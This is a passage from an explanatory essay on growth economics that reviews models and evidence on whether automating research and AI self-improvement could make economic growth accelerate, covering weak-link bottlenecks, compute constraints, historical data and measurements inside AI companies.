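σ/(1−α) × λ/(1−φ) > 1

Multiplying both sides by 1−α and rearranging gives

α + σλ/(1−φ) > 1

The second term is Jones's γ. In the example, each term is one third, so the sum is two thirds and growth does not explode, even though machines do all the research. If population grew by 1 percent a year, income per person would eventually grow at a steady 1 percent a year.

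With γ at a third, α has to exceed two thirds. Aghion, Jones and Jones interpret α as the share of goods-making tasks that machines do, so machines would have to do more than two thirds of those tasks as well as all the research. If they did only half the research, the second term would fall to a sixth, and α would have to exceed five sixths.

Jones's estimate of a third includes the effect of the extra capital that new ideas lead to, while σ in the equation above holds capital fixed. The comparable figure is about two ninths, which puts the sum further below 1. The studies of immigration and resettlement gave values of γ between 0.7 and 1.3. With the same correction, the sums are between 0.8 and 1.2, so on that evidence automated research might or might not be enough by itself.

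The original proof of the condition contained an error, which the economist Philip Trammell pointed out and corrected. The condition did not change. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, published a shorter proof that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote when he gave it the problem. The proof also accounts for machines wearing out. Wear rises only in proportion to capital, so once the feedback is strong enough to accelerate growth, wear can delay the explosion but cannot prevent it.

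### Partial automation of research

Below the threshold, moving research from people to machines raises the long-run growth rate, which then stays constant. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) tried to measure this effect. They collected data on the performance and computing cost of 151 deep-learning models published between 2012 and 2021 for two computer-vision tasks, and estimated each research team's skill from its members' publications.

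They inferred from these data that a firm doing research with deep learning in a competitive market would be about five times as capital-intensive as current American research in science and engineering. If all American R&D worked this way, productivity would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as its average over the past 70 years.

The gain can be this large because capital, unlike the number of scientists, grows faster when the economy does. In one of their examples, φ is ½ and the exponent on researchers is 0.4. If research uses no capital, ideas grow at 0.8 times the rate of population growth. This multiple rises to 2 if the exponent on capital is 0.2, to 3.5 if it is 0.3 and to 8 if it is 0.4. As the exponent on capital approaches 0.5, the growth rate of ideas rises without limit.

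Besiroglu and colleagues assume that the exponent stays below that point, so their model rules out an explosion. Their forecast also requires other sciences to use deep learning as heavily as vision research does, which may not be possible for a chemist who has to wait for a reaction.

### When machines also make the goods

If machines do all the work in both research and production, α is 1 and output is A^σ × K. Any γ above zero then satisfies the condition, no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find.

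Even without new ideas, this economy would grow fast, because machines could build more machines without being limited by a shortage of workers. In a review of the economic literature, first issued in 2020 and since revised, Trammell and Korinek find across models that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate and reduce workers' share of income. Wages could rise or fall, since workers would get a shrinking share of rapidly growing output. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it, as in the example where α is a third.

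An earlier version of their review put more weight on research. Besiroglu and colleagues summarise it as saying that automating production could raise the growth rate once, while automating research could raise it without bound. Both conclusions follow from the equations, in which automated production causes the first large jump in growth and automated research then keeps the growth rate rising.

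Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that AI can replace workers throughout the economy. They start from the argument that a second, identical factory doubles output, which implies that α is 1 once machines staff the factory. Using Bloom and co-authors' figures for the American economy, they put γ at 0.32, so growth would accelerate as long as α exceeded 0.68. Growth could therefore accelerate even if the economy depended to a fair degree on land or other inputs that investment cannot increase.

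In these papers, "explosive" growth usually means a growth rate that keeps rising, even if it is still far below 30 percent a year. For example, a fully automated economy with σ and λ at 1, φ at −2 and no wear on machines takes 150 years to go from 3 percent annual growth to 30 percent if it is on its accelerating path. From 10 percent, it takes 33 years. The starting rate depends on how cheaply machines can do a worker's job.

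Erdil and Besiroglu estimate this in a separate model without any new ideas, in which investment goes partly into ordinary capital and partly into AI systems that each do the work of one person. Output grows by more than 30 percent a year if

cost of an AI worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. To estimate the cost, they take a best guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second and price that much computing on current AI chips, which comes to about $15,000. The economy then has to save 20 percent of its output, which is normal for Western countries. If an AI worker cost $30,000, it would have to save 32 percent, and at $150,000 it would have to save everything. The result thus depends on AI software becoming about as efficient as the brain, which nobody can yet confirm. Delays of a few years in investment make less difference.

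They think widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. They warn against much confidence in that estimate, partly because it relies on growth models that nobody has tested under such conditions.

### Several technologies that improve one another

The models so far have a single stock of ideas, but better AI software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research sectors in which progress in each sector helps the others. In their model, higher output also pays for more research in every sector.

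Growth in two sectors can accelerate even if each sector alone would slow down. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in a sector's technology raises the yearly flow of improvements in that sector by 0.6 percent. Alone, the sector would slow down, because the flow has to rise by 1 percent to keep growth constant. Now suppose the same improvement also raises the flow in the other sector by 0.5 percent. If both technologies improve by 1 percent, the flow in each sector rises by 1.1 percent, and growth accelerates.

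In general, two sectors accelerate together if

(effect of 1 on 2) × (effect of 2 on 1) > (1 − own effect of 1) × (1 − own effect of 2)

Jones's condition is a special case in which the two sectors are capital and ideas. Capital's effect on itself is α, ideas' effect on themselves is φ, and their effects on each other are σ and λ, so the condition is σλ > (1−α)(1−φ). With more sectors, the condition is that the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of all these effects exceeds 1. This eigenvalue measures how much the whole network amplifies growth.

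Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. If AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the formula reaches infinity within six years. This holds even if some tasks remain hard to automate, as long as automation advances fast enough.

The simulation needs very little automation outside research compared with the example where α is a third, partly because the sectors feed back on one another and partly because AI is already improving quickly. But it assumes that software research is completely automated, which may be the hardest step. Neither the six-year figure nor Roodman's 2047 is a prediction of when output will become infinite.

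### AI that improves its own software

The quickest form of feedback needs no new factories or chips. AI systems improve the software that trains and runs AI, and the better software lets the same chips do more research. Let A now stand for algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing to reach a given level of capability, and the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. With the number of chips fixed, the number of AI researchers is proportional to A, so

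new ideas per year is proportional to A^λ × A^φ

Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). It rises over time if λ + φ is greater than 1, or equivalently if

λ/(1−φ) > 1

This ratio, the return to software research, is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. If λ is 1 and the return is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 11 percent less time than the one before. If the return is a third, as in the American example with φ at −2, the second doubling takes about four times as long as the first, and progress soon slows to almost nothing.

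When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use this ratio to estimate the return roughly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. One study found that algorithmic efficiency tripled every year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so research effort has also roughly tripled each year. The return is therefore about 1, which is the threshold.

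Other estimates of algorithmic progress give very different answers. The table combines the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list with the assumption that research effort triples every year. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | Implied return |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
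| Pretraining, the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of training | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages, a 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Research effort is uncertain too. If it only doubled each year, the middle estimate would rise from 1.0 to 1.6. The staff figures include people who do not do research, and nobody outside the companies knows how their research budgets divide between people, experiments and running AI systems. Estimates of how much computing went into models released since 2024 are also poor. Researchers usually infer algorithmic progress from the improvement that more computing does not explain, so errors in the computing figures also distort estimates of algorithmic progress.

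The calculation also assumes that both growth rates are steady, which may no longer be true. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than before, a return estimated from earlier years may not apply.

Evidence from software in general is not much clearer. A survey of such estimates by Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho, cited in Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), found that the return could be above 1, but the evidence was imperfect and varied by type of software.

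A return above 1 produces an explosion only if AI can do all the research. While people still do part of it, the outcome also depends on how much a better model adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure model quality with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points. With a return of 1, the feedback sustains itself if each additional point raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

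Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent for each point of the index since early 2025. They base this on a survey in which staff at the AI company Anthropic reported working four times as fast with AI, after the index had risen 16 points. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so they conclude that the feedback does not yet sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

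Their conclusion depends on the return being about 1. If the return is 2.1, as in the last row of the table, the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point, and a gain of 9 percent would exceed it. If the return is 0.4, the threshold rises to around 40 percent. So better surveys of AI users cannot settle the question until someone measures the return more precisely.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research. In their model, the outcome depends on how much automation initially speeds up research, the return to further research, and how far software is from its physical limits. They estimate a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace into one year. That probability is a rough judgement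 because the return to further research is so uncertain.

### Whether scarce computing power blocks the feedback

AI research requires computing power to test ideas, as well as people or AI systems to think of them. If the number of chips is fixed, a larger AI workforce may spend most of its time waiting for experiments to run.

How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, ε. Suppose research currently uses equal weights of labour and computing power. If ε is ½, even an infinite number of AI researchers could only double total research effort, but if ε is 2, effort can grow without limit. Whitfill and Wu work out what each case implies for software that improves itself on fixed hardware.

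| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort as AI researchers multiply | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | approaches a ceiling | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | keeps rising, but less than in proportion | φ + (labour's share × λ) > 1 |
| Above 1 | eventually rises in proportion | φ + λ > 1 |

The first condition is very hard to meet. If φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers would already cause an explosion. The middle case is also stricter than the simple condition. If labour's share is a half, the return λ/(1−φ) has to exceed 2, and only the highest estimate in the earlier table meets that threshold.

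There are reasonable arguments for both high and low substitutability. More researchers can design experiments more carefully, choose between them better and learn more from small ones. But some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so developers eventually have to test ideas at close to full size. More efficient algorithms don't make these tests easier if developers use the gains to build a better frontier model, because each full-size test still takes the same share of their computing power.

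Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate ε from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in that period. If companies responded by using much more computing per employee, that suggests computing and labor are easy to substitute for each other.

Their first version counts total computing power for research and gives an ε of 2.58, so computing power would not block an explosion. Their second version counts how many experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest model, and these became more expensive relative to wages as models grew. It gives an ε of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If ε were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

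We cannot tell from the data which version is right. The data contain only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. More seriously, Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of the computing a company used to train its models, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

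Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI spent about 90 percent of its R&D computing in 2024 on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one, compared with the one to three that Whitfill and Wu used, though the two figures may not count the same things. A constant error in the ratio would not affect Whitfill and Wu's estimates of ε. But if the ratio is this uncertain for one well-known company in a recent year, nobody can be confident that it stayed the same for a decade.

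Computing power could also limit the feedback in a way that neither version captures. A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms have improved more for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where T is the computing power for training. If T is 100 and A rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. If A then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000. In a world like this, automated researchers could find much better algorithms and still have to wait for more chips before the algorithms were of any use. Real algorithms are unlikely to be this restrictive, but the finding weakens any forecast that treats better software and more hardware as interchangeable.

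All these limits apply fully only if the number of chips is fixed, but it currently more than triples every year. Better AI also brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. If computing power is the bottleneck, progress would therefore slow to roughly the pace at which companies can build and install hardware. This would make a sudden explosion from software alone much less likely, but it would not rule out the slower feedback through the whole economy.

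### What the historical record contributes

The feedback from machines has the same mathematical form as the older feedback from people. In the Malthusian economy, people did all the work, land was fixed, and population growth accelerated if γ was greater than d, the loss from crowding more people onto the same land. If machines do all the work and land is still fixed with an exponent of d, then α is 1−d, and the condition α + γ > 1 becomes γ > d, as before. If growth did accelerate over thousands of years because more people found more ideas, that is evidence that this kind of feedback can overcome both crowding and the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

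The historical acceleration is weaker evidence about an economy in which only research is automated. When α is a third, growth in that economy accelerates only if γ is above two thirds. A long acceleration in farming societies shows only that γ was greater than d, which was probably a third or less.

Erdil and Besiroglu cite two other facts that fit a theory in which growth depends on the number of researchers. World output stopped accelerating in the middle of the twentieth century, when population growth began to slow in many countries, and the fastest long-run economic growth so far has roughly matched the fastest population growth. They treat this as moderately strong support for explosive growth once AI can replace workers. That seems somewhat generous, because the slowdown happened only once and also fits a model with one permanent jump to industrial growth. They acknowledge that if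 institutions are the deeper cause of growth, adding workers may not accelerate it.

Davidson argues that 120 years of steady growth is too little evidence to rule out another rise in the growth rate, since growth rates have risen before. Those years are also weak evidence about the effect of automated research on growth, because people did nearly all the research.

No historical series can show the return to AI research. In the cases Bloom and co-authors studied, assuming λ = 1, the return was about 0.15 for corn and soybeans, a third for the American economy and 5 for transistors. The return to AI software research could easily exceed the threshold of 1 if the field resembles transistors, but would fall far short if it resembles crop breeding. An average over thousands of years and every kind of technology does not show which comparison is better.

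Computer chips also show that a technology can contribute to its own improvement without its progress accelerating. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. But chip makers still needed more and more researchers to keep Moore's Law at a steady pace, because people did most of the work. Machines have never replaced the researchers themselves, so we can't use growth data to determine whether AI systems could.

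## What could slow an AI-driven acceleration, and what is measured so far

Machines that do research speed up growth only if the rest of the economy can use what they find. If some necessary tasks stay slow, they limit total output no matter how fast everything else becomes. Economists call these tasks weak links. The idea comes from another 1993 paper by Kremer. Conversable Economist traces the idea partly to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because its rubber seals had turned brittle in the cold.

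### The weak-links formula

Suppose a delivery takes an hour to load and an hour to drive. If driving became instant, each delivery would still take an hour, so a worker could make at most twice as many deliveries a day.

The same limit applies to a whole economy if every task is essential. Let s be the share of total income that a group of tasks now earns, and suppose AI makes those tasks available in unlimited amounts while nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

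(1−s)^(ε/(ε−1))

where ε is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, or how easily more of one can make up for less of another. The delivery example corresponds to an ε of 0.5, for which the factor is simply 1/(1−s). The table gives the rise in output for several values.

| Share of income (s) | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| 33% | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
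| 50% | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

As ε approaches 1, the gain becomes infinite, because no task is essential any longer.

In slides of 1 May 2026 for "A.I. and Our Economic Future", Jones applies this to software, which is 2 percent of GDP, and concludes that infinite software would make us just 2 percent richer. That is the result when ε is 0.5. Doubling the amount of software would deliver half of that gain, and a tenfold increase would deliver nine tenths.

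In a more ambitious example from the published version of Jones's essay, as reported by Conversable Economist, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. The formula gives the same figure if ε is 0.2. If ε were 0.5, the same change would double GDP, so the modest result depends heavily on a low ε.

It also depends on nothing else changing. Suppose cognitive work, other work and capital each earn a third of income, and ε is 0.3. Unlimited cognitive work then raises output by 19 percent. But if the displaced office workers moved to the other jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the labour available for those jobs would double, and output would rise by about 48 percent. Many would do them less well, so the gain would probably lie between the two figures.

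Evidence on ε is indirect. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a value of 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. One review of these studies finds an average of 0.3, while two recent papers estimate 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These figures should be upper limits for ε, because they include the gain from moving tasks from people to machines. With an upper limit of 0.7, ε could still be well above 0.3.

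Their second piece of evidence is the share of business income spent on computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously. A falling share is expected if ε is below 1, because the price of computing then falls faster than its quantity grows. But computers did a fairly fixed range of work in that period. Machines that keep taking over new tasks could account for a rising share of income even if ε is low.

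Jones also argues that, because of weak links, AI could help someone do serious damage long before it transforms the economy. Large economic gains require machines that can do nearly all the essential tasks, but an attacker needs to break only one link. For example, an AI system that is superhuman at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system.

### How much past growth came from automation

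Jones and Tonetti try to measure how weak links affected past growth. In their model, either people or machines do each task, and a firm switches to a machine once it costs no more than a worker.

The switch itself saves nothing, because at that moment the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards. If machines improve by 3.6 percent a year more than workers do, then after 20 years the machine does the task at about half the worker's cost. This leads to a simple equation:

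productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's)

The baseline includes people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity, such as better use of resources. Version 0.4 of the paper, dated 29 March 2026, covers American private business from 1950 to 2023. Productivity grew 1.2 percent a year, the baseline was at most −0.1 percent, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Capital earned 35 percent of income, so machines account for essentially all the growth.

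The official data already remove the effect of rising education, which makes a baseline near zero more plausible than it sounds. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better today's graduate would be than a 1950 graduate at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer, and the answer is probably not much.

To calculate the baseline, they need to know how fast machines took over tasks, which no statistical agency records. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that were essential to an industry both in 1950 and today and that people could in principle do. The tool then estimated how far each task was automated in each decade. For private business, the average estimate rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

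In their thought experiment, machines improve after 1950 as fast as they actually did, but firms can use them only for the tasks already automated by then. Those tasks become so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero, and the remaining tasks hold the economy back. In version 0.4, at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 disappears.

This figure is sensitive to the paper's assumptions. With an ε of 0.1 it falls to 57 percent, and with 0.5 it rises to 134 percent, meaning that productivity would have declined. The automation rate matters even more. If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines may have improved by as little as 0.1 points a year more than people, and the paper gives no figure for the lost growth. Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in version 0.3, of 15 January 2026. A language model with information about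 how an industry developed might easily overstate how steadily automation advanced, and nobody has yet checked ChatGPT's answers against a careful historical count.

The answer also depends on what counts as automation. If it means only the moment when a task switches from people to machines, its contribution is zero. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, puts the contribution at around half. In version 0.3, freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated "essentially all" productivity growth. The drafts consistently show that machines became far more valuable as firms used them for more tasks, but their estimates of automation's contribution differ.

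### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of output funds new ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They use Jones's research equation, with λ = 1 and φ = −2.

In the first of two simulations, machines keep improving as they have in private business since 1950. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Each simulation has three versions: machines eventually do everything, 3 percent of tasks always need people, or the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

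The figures have changed between drafts. The latest come from the blog Bayesian Investor, whose author heard Jones speak and then read a version of the paper that uses an ε of 0.2.

| Version | Automation continues as in the past | Machines everywhere improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (15 January 2026) | output 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% by 2060 | no such simulation |
| 0.4 (29 March 2026) | income per person 13% above trend by 2060; growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 | growth above 6% by 2030 and near 10% by 2040; infinite income before 2060 unless some tasks always need people |
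| Later draft, as quoted by Bayesian Investor | not quoted | growth of 13% by 2040 |

Jones's 1 May slides also show growth reaching 13 percent in the fast simulation. On its own, a lower ε should slow growth, so other inputs must have changed too.

In the slow simulation of version 0.4, the three endings are indistinguishable for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines can do everything, and falls to about 0.5 percent a year if 3 percent of tasks always need people. We therefore could not tell from the next few decades of data which ending to expect.

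Whether growth explodes in the third ending depends on the strength of the feedback, F, which version 0.4 approximates as

F ≈ (people's rate of improvement + automation rate ÷ (1−ε)) ÷ output growth

If F is below 1, income per person eventually grows at F × n ÷ (1−F), where n is population growth. If F is above 1, growth explodes. The full calculation gives an F of 0.95 for the slow simulation and 2.06 for the fast one. If population grows 1 percent a year, an F of 0.95 means income per person eventually grows 19 percent a year, although the economy takes far more than a century to reach that rate.

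Even the "business as usual" case is thus very close to an explosion. In version 0.3, the baseline had an F above 1, which put it past the threshold for an explosion. The forecasts for 2060 barely changed between the two drafts, so the prediction of slow growth for several decades is more robust than the model's implications for the distant future. But that prediction still relies on ChatGPT's estimates. If the automation rate were half as high, the approximation would give an F of about 0.57 and long-run growth of only 1.3 percent a year.

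The fast simulation starts too high, with growth of 4.2 percent a year around 2020, twice the actual rate. It describes an economy that had already been transformed by then, so its dates are best read as showing how long an explosion might take once machines everywhere start to improve as quickly as it assumes. In version 0.4, the explosion takes about 40 years.

### Objections to the slow forecast

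Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The main disagreement is about when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. The blog expects this around the end of the decade, and reads the slow simulation as implying the 2040s or later.

Jones and Tonetti mention several tasks that people will probably keep doing for decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor thinks AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The argument is that AI systems began to learn in a general way about a decade ago, so skills now carry over from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they would show little of this change.

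This is a fair criticism of the data. The evidence for the 2030 date is weaker because it comes largely from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and the blog extends that trend from cognitive tasks to physical ones. Jones points out in his slides that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years since a 2005 contest run by DARPA, an American defence research agency. This is only one example, though, and most of those years came before the change the blog describes.

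The blog also claims that the slow growth in the model comes almost entirely from the low ε and hardly at all from the automation rate. The approximation for F suggests otherwise, since raising ε from 0.3 to 0.5 increases F from about 1 to 1.3, while doubling the automation rate increases it to 1.8. This supports the blog's main argument, which is about faster automation.

It argues more convincingly that once machines can do all the work, ε no longer measures how much a shortage of people limits growth. Something else, perhaps energy, will be scarce, and the weak-links formula applies to that too. But investment can produce more power stations, while it cannot quickly produce more people, so such a shortage could delay growth for years without holding it down permanently.

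Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the historical accounting but doubts that it tells us much about AI. In response to the January figures, Coey suggests five changes to the model.

Companies may direct research at the tasks that hold them back, whereas the model assumes that new ideas improve machines at every task by the same percentage. Companies have always had reasons to work on expensive bottlenecks, so the historical automation rate already includes some of this effect. That rate could still rise if AI makes research easier to direct.

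A related suggestion is to model ideas about AI separately from other ideas, since a single stock of ideas cannot represent AI that improves itself. Version 0.4, which came out 18 days after Coey's article, added the simulation based on computers. That simulation makes all machines improve faster but still has only one stock of ideas. The network model by Davidson and co-authors does separate ideas about AI from other ideas.

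Coey also questions whether λ and φ would stay the same if AI helped scientists find and combine earlier work. F is proportional to λ/(1−φ), so raising φ from −2 to −1 would increase F by half, from 0.95 to about 1.4. Growth in the slow simulation would then eventually explode.

The fourth suggestion, adding a separate stock of "digital workers", changes the model less than it seems to. Machines in the model can already fully replace people at a given task, so in these terms an AI worker is a very good machine. But the model has no way for machines to become good at many different tasks within a few years.

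The last suggestion is that people and AI will do many tasks together. In the model, a task uses either labour or capital, so a computer never makes a person better at a task that people still do. If AI tools helped a nurse look after twice as many patients, they would relieve the bottleneck without replacing the nurse.

Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of working by treating them as new procedures for old tasks. Farmers, for example, have tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. This approach handles new methods reasonably well, but not cooperation within a task. Coey concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model" and that extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

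### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching acceleration

William Nordhaus searched economic statistics for early signs of a singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He used the term to mean a point after which computing and AI make growth accelerate sharply.

The central question in Nordhaus's paper is whether information can easily replace other goods and inputs. If it can, people will spend a growing share of their income on it as it gets cheaper, and firms will replace workers with information capital, such as computers and software. Growth speeds up as that capital comes to dominate production. If information is a poor substitute, its share shrinks as it gets cheaper, and the slow-growing parts of the economy limit overall growth. Nordhaus derived seven predictions from this and compared them with American data since the Second World War.

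| Test | Sign of an approaching acceleration | Verdict in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | moves towards information goods as they get cheaper | no |
| Productivity | grows faster and faster | no |
| Capital's share of income | rises towards 100% | yes, but slowly |
| Capital relative to output | rises ever faster | no |
| Price of capital goods | falls ever faster | no |
| Information capital | makes up a growing share of all capital | yes |
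| Wages | grow faster and faster | no |

Five of the seven tests failed. Nordhaus extended the trends for the two that passed and found that they would take on the order of a century to reach the critical point, so he concluded that the singularity was not near.

Later data strengthen one of the positive results. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for private business, capital's share of income was 33 percent in both 1975 and 2000, then rose to 42 percent by 2023. But at the pace since 2000, it would take about another 150 years to reach 100 percent.

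The result for information capital may have reversed. If computers earned 4.3 percent of business income around 2000 and earn 3.0 percent now, their share of all capital income has fallen from about 13 percent to 7 percent. Nordhaus used a broader measure of information capital, so his result and these figures are not strictly comparable. The current boom in AI data centres could push the share up again.

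In Jones and Tonetti's model, the capital share can rise with an ε of only 0.3, because machines keep taking over tasks, and growth can stay near 2 percent for decades while this happens. A rising share therefore need not show that capital easily replaces labour, which is how Nordhaus read it, and it is compatible with both slow and explosive growth.

The wage test has a similar weakness. Nordhaus's prediction fits an economy that still needs human workers, who therefore gain as everything around them becomes more productive. If machines can replace people at every task, growth might explode while wages fall, so a lack of wage growth would not show that the explosion is far away.

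### What American growth shows so far

Jones's slides of May 2026 show American income per person still growing at its old rate of 2 percent a year. That rate held through the arrival of electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Some of these technologies also automated parts of research, through better instruments and computing, without changing the long-run growth rate.

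One interpretation is that AI will do no more for growth than earlier inventions did. Jones also considers a more pessimistic one, in which growth would have slowed without those inventions and AI keeps it at 2 percent for a while longer. On that view, AI could be very useful without visibly changing the growth rate.

The absence of an acceleration so far is only weak evidence against explosive growth in the next century. In the slow simulation of version 0.4, automation raises growth from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent over roughly half a century. Ordinary recessions and recoveries would hide a change this gradual for many years.

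Forecasts of very fast growth are easier to test. Growth would have to pass through 5 and 10 percent a year to reach 30 percent by 2040, and American output per person has never grown at such rates for long outside a recovery or a war. Forecasts of smaller effects over the next decade are harder to test. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which would be too small to detect in the data. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 0.7 points, which would raise growth from its average of 1.2 percent to 1.9 percent, but productivity growth has changed by more than that before, as it did during the computer boom of the late 1990s.

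GDP may also be a poor guide to the benefits. Conversable Economist suggests that better treatments for cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's could matter more to people than the extra output.

### Measurements inside AI companies

If AI is speeding up its own development, the effect should appear in AI companies before it appears in GDP. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that this feedback does not yet sustain itself.

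That estimate relies on the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic also assessed the company as a whole and reported no sustained doubling of its pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Both results are self-reported, and outsiders cannot check them.

Weak links can explain the difference between the two. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If researchers become four times as fast while the chips and everything else stay the same, total research effort rises by only a third with an ε of 0.5. Even if fast people could replace chips perfectly, effort would only double. Individuals at a company could therefore become four times as fast while the company's overall pace increased much less.

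A related problem arises inside the software. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process infinitely efficient would halve the total computing, and progress would then stop until someone improved the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in spurts like this, because AI is likely to be better at some parts of the work than others. Some parts also have natural limits. Code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

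For the same reason, an acceleration in AI research might hardly affect the economy. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as optimising code and parts of mathematics, and these tasks also help AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. It could continue for some time while AI remained mediocre at work that is hard to check or has little data. Faster progress on research benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about future GDP.

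The computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. That is well above the lowest estimate for small models, 1.5-fold a year, even though GPT-2 is small by present standards. Outsiders still lack some of the most basic figures. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish what they spend on staff, on experiments and on running AI systems that do research, along with the share of technical advances that AI produced.

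Such figures would be more informative than the speed of progress alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the feedback with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of AI systems if the number is above 1, and the effects die out if it is below 1. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be rapid while it is below 1, for example because companies are buying more chips.

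The difference would be hard to see early on. Suppose an improvement of 1 percent leads to further improvements in each later generation. After five generations, the gains add up to about 4 percent with a reproduction number of 0.9 and about 6 percent with 1.1. But the total can never exceed 10 percent in the first case, while it grows without limit in the second.
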